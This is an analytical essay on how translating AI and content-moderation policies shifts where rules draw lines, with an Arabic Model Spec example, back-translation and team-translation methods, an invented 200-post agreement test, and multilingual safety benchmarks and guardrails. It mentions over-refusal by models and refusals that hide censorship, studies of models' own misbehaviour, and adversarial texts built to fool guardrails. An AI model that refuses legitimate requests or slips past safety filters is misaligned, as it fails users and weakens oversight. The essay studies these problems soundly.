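*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, contrasts OpenAI's detailed behavioural guidelines with Anthropic's practice of training against a constitution of principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, written primarily for its model, Claude. It has a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains what behaviour Anthropic wants and why. One passage describes a deployer who tells Claude to reply only in formal English and a user who writes in French. Anthropic asks Claude to work out whether the deployer cared about formality or about English. If the context doesn't help, Claude might reply formally in both languages.

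Explaining a rule also helps its translator, who can use the rule's purpose to choose between two possible words, as the judges did in the butter coupon case. But an explanation has many more sentences to translate than a prohibition, and a small shift in the meaning of one reason can affect several rules at once. A public translation of Anthropic's constitution would also be a different text from the one Anthropic uses in training.

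There is some evidence that models carry reasons over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits.

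These findings cover transfer between situations but not between languages. A model that learned Anthropic's reasons from English documents might apply them equally well in Amharic, or it might not connect an Amharic word with the concept it learned in English. Researchers would have to train models in one language and test them in the other to find out. OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

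Meta's internal document "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters described in August 2025, relied heavily on examples. In more than 200 pages, it set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI products. Some examples permitted romantic conversations with children, and an accurate translation would have carried that permission into other languages. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called those examples mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

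Another of Meta's examples covered requests for an image of the singer Taylor Swift topless, with her hands covering her breasts. Meta suggested showing her holding an enormous fish instead. A contractor in another country could replace Swift with a local singer and still not know what made the fish acceptable. Any harmless object might do, or the object might have to cover as much of her as her hands would have. Examples show moderators and raters how to classify a few cases on either side of a category boundary, but a translator who wants to replace an example needs to know the principle behind it.

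### One rule in Arabic

Under the Model Spec, models should refuse requests for help with "illicit behavior". The following Arabic sentence is an illustration based on a shortened form of that rule, not an official translation.

على المساعد أن يرفض مساعدة المستخدم في أي سلوك غير قانوني.

It means "The assistant must refuse to help the user with any illegal behaviour". The last two words, *ghayr qanuni*, refer to state law. A translator could replace them with *ghayr mashru'* (غير مشروع), "unlawful" or "illegitimate", or with *ghayr shar'i* (غير شرعي), which contains the adjective that Facebook's Arabic rules used for "legal". The rest of the sentence would stay the same, but a reader could draw different conclusions about what the model should do:

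| Request | *ghayr qanuni* | *ghayr mashru'* | *ghayr shar'i*, in its religious sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer of the Cairo bank asks how interest on a loan works | help | probably help | possibly refuse, because many Muslims consider interest forbidden |
| A married man in Tunis asks how to take a second wife | refuse, because Tunisia bans polygamy | probably refuse | possibly help, because Islamic law traditionally permits it |
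| A user wants a joke about the ruler of a country that punishes such jokes | refuse | unclear | probably help |

The religious word would make the rule both too broad and too narrow. The rule could stop the bank's chatbot from explaining the bank's own loans, yet allow the chatbot to help someone commit a crime in Tunisia. *Ghayr qanuni* ("not legal") avoids these problems, but it would make the rule cover violations of every law in every country, including laws against mocking a ruler.

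The translation also affects what the user learns when the model refuses the joke. In English, the Model Spec has a root rule about "illicit behavior" and a separate system rule about "applicable laws". The rule about laws requires the model to tell users about an omission, but only if the omission goes beyond the Spec's own limits. If the translator uses *qanuni* in both rules, a joke that breaks a local law also counts as illicit behaviour. The refusal then falls within the Spec's own limits, so the model no longer has to tell the user that a national law was the reason. The translator would have removed OpenAI's safeguard against silent censorship, even though the word is an ordinary and correct translation of "illegal".

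Using *ghayr mashru'* for "illicit" and *qanuni* for "laws" would keep the two rules distinct in Arabic. The United Nations uses *ghayr mashru'* in the Arabic title of its 1988 convention on illicit drug trafficking, so lawyers would recognise it. But OpenAI would still have to decide what "illicit" covers, because the English word can mean forbidden by law, rules or custom.

Translating the Spec's existing examples would not settle this, because they are about bombs and shooting people, which state law, Islamic law and custom all forbid. OpenAI says it prefers examples close to an important decision boundary, and for this rule an Arabic reader needs an example on which the three disagree, such as the loan. A capable model would probably infer from the rest of the Spec that OpenAI isn't enforcing Islamic law, but a rater or a bank manager with only the Arabic sentence would have much less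 context.

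## Ways to translate a policy and test whether it still draws the same lines

Both *ghayr qanuni* and *ghayr mashru'* are good Arabic for "illicit," so it is hard to choose between them by argument. A company could instead have raters or a guardrail judge the same requests under each version of the policy and compare the decisions. Before testing, it has to decide how far a local version may depart from the source version.

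### Translating, adapting or writing locally

Suppose an American marketplace app bans users from selling "prescription medicines, such as Adderall", a stimulant that some students trade at exam time. The app is about to open in Egypt, where the name means little to most people.

| Approach | Rule in Egypt | Who decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the source version | no prescription medicines, such as Adderall | a translator | the example tells readers nothing |
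| Adapt examples and terms | no prescription medicines, such as tramadol, a painkiller with a large illegal market in Egypt | a translator, with a pharmacist or lawyer | a new example shifts the category boundary unnoticed |
| Write the category locally | no sales of the medicines that an Egyptian team considers dangerous | policy staff in Egypt | users in two countries live under different rules |

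A translated rule is the easiest to maintain, because the translator can find the sentence that each change in the English affects. Adaptation keeps the rule and makes it easier to understand, but it can raise questions that the English authors may never have considered. For example, some medicines need a prescription in one country and not in another, so the adapter has to ask which country's law the app's rule refers to. A local team can cover dangers that the Americans didn't think of, but the company then can't easily tell whether a difference between its Egyptian and American decisions is a mistake.

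One policy can combine these approaches. The app could translate its definition of a sale, adapt the examples of medicines, and let Egyptian staff write a category for remedies sold only in Egypt.

A faithful translation can also keep a legal assumption that is false where the translation is used. AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union translated English test prompts into nine languages and put them to two AI models. They wanted a shared way to test models in many languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired on January 1, 2016, so the prompt no longer tested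 for infringement. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that literal translations are insufficient.

The Canadian team wrote its Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A company that orders "a Cantonese version" therefore hasn't specified which legal culture the translation should reflect.

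Some companies leave the policy in English and translate the posts instead. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, accept that guardrails built this way catch obvious violations, but object that translation adds delay and cost and can destroy the context needed to recognise harm. One of the Mandarin posts in the survey by Lien and Vishwanath meant "You go die", but English speakers saw it automatically translated as "Monkey". A better English policy would not help a moderator who sees only that translation.

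### Back-translation

In back-translation, which Internews recommended for the platforms' rules, a second translator, who must not have seen the original, translates the text back into English. A manager who can't read the translation can then compare the two English texts. This check would probably have exposed the missing "not" in the German version of the AI Act, and it is an inexpensive way to find omissions, wrong numbers and badly mistranslated words.

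Back-translation works badly when a word's closest dictionary equivalent has different associations. A translator might use *taharrush* for "harassment" in an Arabic rule. The second translator would very likely turn it back into "harassment", and the manager would see a perfect match. But Arabic speakers mostly use *taharrush* for sexual harassment, so many users would conclude that the rule allows someone to send a neighbour fifty non-sexual insults a day.

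Back-translation also tends to hide register, meaning how formal, polite or crude the wording is. A rule in stiff legal Arabic may come back as plain English because the second translator is a good writer. An insulting word for migrants, like the one in Facebook's Amharic rules, may come back as a neutral one. A sensible change can also look like an error, as when the first translator replaces Adderall with tramadol, so a translator who expects this check has a reason to stay close to the English.

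Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) give figures in *Lost in Localization* that show how misleading back-translation can be. They built RabakBench, a collection of texts for testing guardrails in Singapore. They used GPT-4o mini to translate rude and slangy texts from Singlish, the country's English-based creole, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The same model translated the results back, and a program scored how close they were in meaning to the originals. Speakers of each language also rated a sample of the translations.

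| Language | Similarity after back-translation, out of 100 | Readers' rating of machine translations, out of 5 | Readers' rating of translations chosen by language experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77.1 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 80.1 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 80.5 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

Tamil scored highest on back-translation, but readers rated it lowest by a wide margin. Only two people rated the Tamil, and they may have been strict, since they gave even the experts' translations 3.30. But strictness alone doesn't explain why they rated the machine's translations so much lower than the experts'. Singlish has many Hokkien and Malay words with no direct Tamil equivalent, and a model can probably recover the original from its own awkward Tamil even when a Tamil speaker would find the sentence strange.

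### Translation by a team

Survey researchers have a similar problem. If a question about trust in the police is slightly stronger in Polish than in Portuguese, a difference between the two countries' answers may come from the wording. The European Social Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries, uses a team method known as TRAPD, after the initials of its five steps. Applied to the harassment rule, it would go roughly like this:

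1. **Translation.** Two translators work separately. One writes *taharrush*, and the other writes *mudayaqa*, a broader word for bothering or pestering someone.
2. **Review.** The translators compare their versions with a reviewer who knows the policy. Their disagreement shows that "harassment" needs a decision.
3. **Adjudication.** Someone with authority asks the policy's authors whether the rule covers non-sexual abuse, learns that it does, and chooses *mudayaqa*.
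4. **Pretesting.** Arabic speakers who haven't seen the English explain the rule in their own words and apply it to a few posts. Some of them think *mudayaqa* includes a single annoying message, so the team adds "repeated".
5. **Documentation.** The team records the choice and the reason for it, so that the next translator doesn't change the word back.

The method works better than back-translation for this kind of error because everyone who compares the versions can read Arabic. It also lets translators ask the policy's authors questions, as the EU's lawyer-linguists can. It needs at least three skilled people for each language, plus readers for the pretest, which is a lot for a company that changes its rules every month. The company could keep the full procedure for definitions and new categories, and have one translator and one reviewer handle small edits. The documentation would save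 time on those edits because an editor could see which words the team had chosen for a reason.

Pretesting brings users in after the team has a draft, while in co-translation they work on the draft with the translator. The translator explains what the rule covers, and the users suggest words and examples that their neighbours would understand. A few Ethiopian users working on the draft would probably have objected to *met'e* at once. But volunteers tend to be more educated and more interested in the subject than other users, so the finished text still needs a pretest with people who didn't work on it. Some participants will also object to the rule itself. The translator can pass on their objections but shouldn't settle them by choosing a softer word.

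Lien and Vishwanath suggest giving randomly chosen speakers of a post's language a multiple-choice question about what Facebook should do with the post. In their own survey, they excluded 36% of the English-speaking respondents and 12% of the Mandarin-speaking ones for marking two or more harmless posts, such as a birthday greeting, as violations. A company that pretests a rule on users should include a few harmless posts too, or it may mistake inattention for a bad translation.

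### A test with 200 posts

A pretest with a dozen readers can find a confusing word, but the company needs a larger set of posts to measure how many decisions the translation changes. In this invented test, only the language of the policy changes. A guardrail judges 200 Arabic posts twice, once with the English harassment rule and once with a translation that uses *taharrush*.

Native speakers should write the test posts, and most should fall near the category boundary. A guardrail will pass "good morning" and block a death threat under almost any wording of the policy, so a test full of these would show near-perfect agreement even if the translation had moved the boundary. Translated English posts would be a poor substitute because they contain the insults, jokes and hints that English speakers use, and would not include a post that depends on Egyptian slang. The writers should also come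 from different places and backgrounds, since one person's idea of a borderline insult may be too narrow.

The guardrail reaches these decisions:

| | Violation under the Arabic rule | No violation under the Arabic rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation under the English rule | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| No violation under the English rule | 22 | 118 | 140 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

**Agreement** is the share of posts that get the same decision under both versions. Here it is 48 plus 118 out of 200, or 83%. Agreement can be high even when a translation is useless. If the Arabic rule were so garbled that the guardrail never found a violation, the two versions would still agree on 70% of the posts, the 140 that the English rule allows.

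**Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The guardrail finds violations in 30% of the posts under the English rule and 35% under the Arabic one. If the two sets of decisions had nothing to do with each other, both would find a violation in 0.30 × 0.35, or 10.5%, of the posts, and neither would in 0.70 × 0.65, or 45.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 56%. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

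$$\kappa = \frac{0.83 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.61$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0, which the garbled rule would score, means agreement no better than chance. A kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is commonly called "substantial", but that shouldn't reassure the company much, because about one decision in six still depends on which version the guardrail is given.

**McNemar's test** asks whether the translation makes the guardrail stricter or more lenient overall. It uses only the 34 posts on which the versions disagree. If the translation had no overall effect on strictness, these posts should split about evenly, and the test measures how far the actual split of 22 to 12 is from that:

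$$\frac{(22 - 12)^2}{22 + 12} = \frac{100}{34} \approx 2.94$$

The result would have to reach 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the company can't conclude either that the Arabic rule is stricter or that the two rules are equally strict. With the same proportions, a test of slightly more than 260 posts would have given a significant result.

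McNemar's test also doesn't measure how many decisions changed. If the versions disagreed on all 200 posts, with 100 in each direction, the test statistic would be zero. Glider's scores in the Persian experiment showed a milder form of this cancellation.

The company runs the English version again to separate the effect of the translation from variation between runs. The two English runs differ on 10 posts, or 5%. Ordinary variation would account for about 5 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement between the English and Arabic versions. The other 12 points, or about 24 posts, probably come from the translation. This is a rough estimate because the guardrail may be less consistent with the Arabic rule, so the company should run that version twice too. If the two English runs had differed on 15% of the posts, the company would have little reason to blame the translation.

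The national institutes ran their English test three times and their Japanese test twice. Vij and colleagues call the results "sufficiently consistent" but do not report how many verdicts changed, and they based their findings on one run per language. They recommend running the test several times in every language next time and trying the AI judge's instructions in different languages. The institutes may not have done so yet, since *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three joint exercises, the last in July 2025.

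None of these measures shows which version is right. A guardrail can also make the same mistake under both versions, so native speakers should check some of the 166 posts on which they agree. In the institutes' exercise, human annotators disagreed with the AI judge on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common disagreement, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

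The company learns most from reading the 34 posts on which the versions disagree. Suppose most of the 12 that violate only the English rule are repeated insults about someone's cooking or driving, and most of the 22 that violate only the Arabic rule are single compliments on a stranger's looks. Both groups point to the word *taharrush*, which suggests sexual behaviour and leaves out other abuse, so it causes both over-enforcement and under-enforcement. The company should replace the word and test the new version on new posts, because a translator who has studied the old ones could fix those 34 decisions and little else.

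### Tests and filters built locally

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for AI safety in other languages still start from English. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and calls translation from English the dominant way of producing the data. Only two consist entirely of translations. Native speakers wrote all the material for eight, AI generated all of it for two, and the other 25 mix these methods. The mixtures can still rely heavily on English. In PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, machine translation produced 77% of the 1.91 million training samples.

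The main attraction of translation is that it takes less work than collecting examples in each language. More than 20 institutions worked on a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, while a program can translate a list of English prompts in minutes. But translated prompts tend to be in standard, formal language. Mustafa and Wu cite an Indonesian benchmark on which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or Javanese.

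The review also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, such as native data and locally chosen categories, but these scores are less reliable than its counts. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu rescored 12 without seeing the first scores. Their scores matched exactly in 51% of cases and were within one point in 92%, but on this scale only a 0 paired with a 2 differs by more than one point. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more heavily, was 0.43 overall and only 0.21 for native data, the quality that matters most here. They then clarified the definitions that had caused the most trouble and revised the scores, but did not report a new agreement figure.

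RabakBench tied for the highest score in the review, with 14 points out of 18. Built mostly by researchers at Singapore's government technology agency, it started from 1,341 Singlish texts. Many came from local web forums, and AI models generated 293 of them to fool guardrails. Six fluent speakers labelled 50 examples in six categories, including hate, insults and self-harm. The three AI models that agreed best with these speakers then labelled all the texts by majority vote, with an average kappa of 0.70 against the human labels. Translating the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil brought the total to 5,364, and the translations kept the Singlish labels.

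Chua and colleagues tested 13 guardrails on it. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for four of them:

| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

The comparison between guardrails isn't quite fair. gpt-oss-safeguard received RabakBench's own categories as its policy, while the others used categories that matched them only roughly. Amazon's guardrail was also one of five attacked to produce the hardest texts. But neither problem explains why WildGuard did well in Singlish and found almost nothing in Tamil. Poor Tamil translations can't be the whole explanation either, because Qwen3Guard scored 83.3 on the same texts.

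Local authors can also draw an inconsistent boundary. Chua and colleagues criticise guardrails for treating "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) as a sign of suicide risk, when Singaporeans commonly say it out of frustration. Yet their own labelling instructions give "Fail exams again confirm jump down MRT track" as an example of suicidal thoughts. A guardrail could therefore score better on their benchmark, RabakBench, by making the mistake they criticise.

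FanarGuard, an Arabic and English filter from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, combines translated and local material. It scores each chatbot answer from 1 to 5 for safety and, separately, for fit with Arab cultural norms. An answer recommending frog meat, for instance, would be safe but would conflict with dietary norms in many Arab societies. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2026) describe training the filter on more than 468,000 pairs of questions and answers scored by AI judges. They translated the safety material from English with Google Translate because language models often refuse to translate unsafe text. Three annotators rated a sample of about 200 translations from the cultural material at an average of 4.49 out of 5, though one translation rendered "euthanasia" as "medical abortion".

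For the cultural score, the team chose topics from conversations in which users of an Arabic chatbot had complained about its answers. It then built a test of 1,008 questions, most of them from such conversations, and three annotators scored 1,448 answers. The best version of FanarGuard differed from the annotators' average by 0.79 points, about as much as each annotator differed from the average of the other two (0.80). AI judges given only written instructions differed by 0.91.

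FanarGuard's result is good, but the comparison slightly favors it because the average of three people's ratings varies less than the average of two. On another measure of how consistently raters score the same answers, the annotators reached 0.64 and FanarGuard 0.54. The filter comes close to a human annotator on this test but does not clearly beat one.

### Local prejudice and censorship

People who write local categories can build in their own prejudices or their government's wishes. RabakBench's labelling instructions take their protected characteristics from Singapore's constitution and its guidelines on fair employment. Neither lists sexuality, so the instructions classify abuse of gay people as "insults" rather than hate. This makes little difference to the benchmark's main scores, which count both as unsafe. But a deployer that blocked hate and only warned users about insults would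 protect Singaporeans less from abuse for being gay than from abuse for their religion.

FanarGuard raises the problem more sharply because its topics include male guardianship laws, leaving Islam and homosexuality. The judges' instructions reserve the top cultural score for answers that strongly respect religious and cultural expectations, or that don't touch on sensitive matters. An answer that balances conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms" gets a 3. Accurate advice to a woman who wants to challenge her guardian's decision could therefore score badly. Using only the safety score may not avoid this, because the judges also had to consider "alignment with Arab culture and Islamic values" when assigning it. The three annotators, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, all had doctorates, so they are a narrow sample of the people whose norms the filter is supposed to represent.

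The Indonesian benchmark has seven local categories, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state's official philosophy. Mustafa and Wu's review gave it full marks for local categories, but that score measures whether a category is local, and a category can be local because the government insists on it. A filter built on these categories might block a Papuan's peaceful call for independence, much as Facebook's guidance for India told moderators to look out for "Free Kashmir".

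One reply is that English policies have local origins too. Facebook's ban on dangerous organisations draws on US government lists, and a policy written with American users in mind may omit caste. Keeping the source version therefore keeps its local prejudices and blind spots. This is a good argument against treating English categories as neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular local category.

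Lucas and colleagues propose a compromise in which rules against the worst harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for making weapons, would apply everywhere, much like OpenAI's red lines. The affected communities would define the other rules. Developers would also have to report how often their models wrongly refuse harmless requests in each language, which should discourage excessive caution.

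The compromise deals better with under-enforcement than with censorship. A worldwide list of forbidden content guarantees a minimum of protection, but it doesn't stop a local team from forbidding much more. Nor does the measure of wrong refusals, because Lucas and colleagues count a refusal as wrong only if "a community-defined policy deems" the request legitimate. If that policy forbids discussion of homosexuality, a model can refuse every question about it without any of those refusals being counted as wrong. Lucas and colleagues take censorship seriously, citing a Freedom House finding that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. Their proposal would be stronger with a second worldwide list, of content that no local version may forbid, such as accurate health information and peaceful criticism of a government.

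The categories also depend on who represents the community. If a majority writes them, the people a category would silence may have no say in it. A company could invite those people separately, and record whether each local category comes from a law, a business precaution or the participants' own judgement. Facebook's slide on India did not clearly separate these sources.

The 200-post test can also compare the source version with a locally written rule. Sensible local differences and prejudices both show up as disagreement, so the test can't separate them. But it produces a list of posts that only the local rule forbids, and people from the groups concerned can read that list and object before the rule takes effect.
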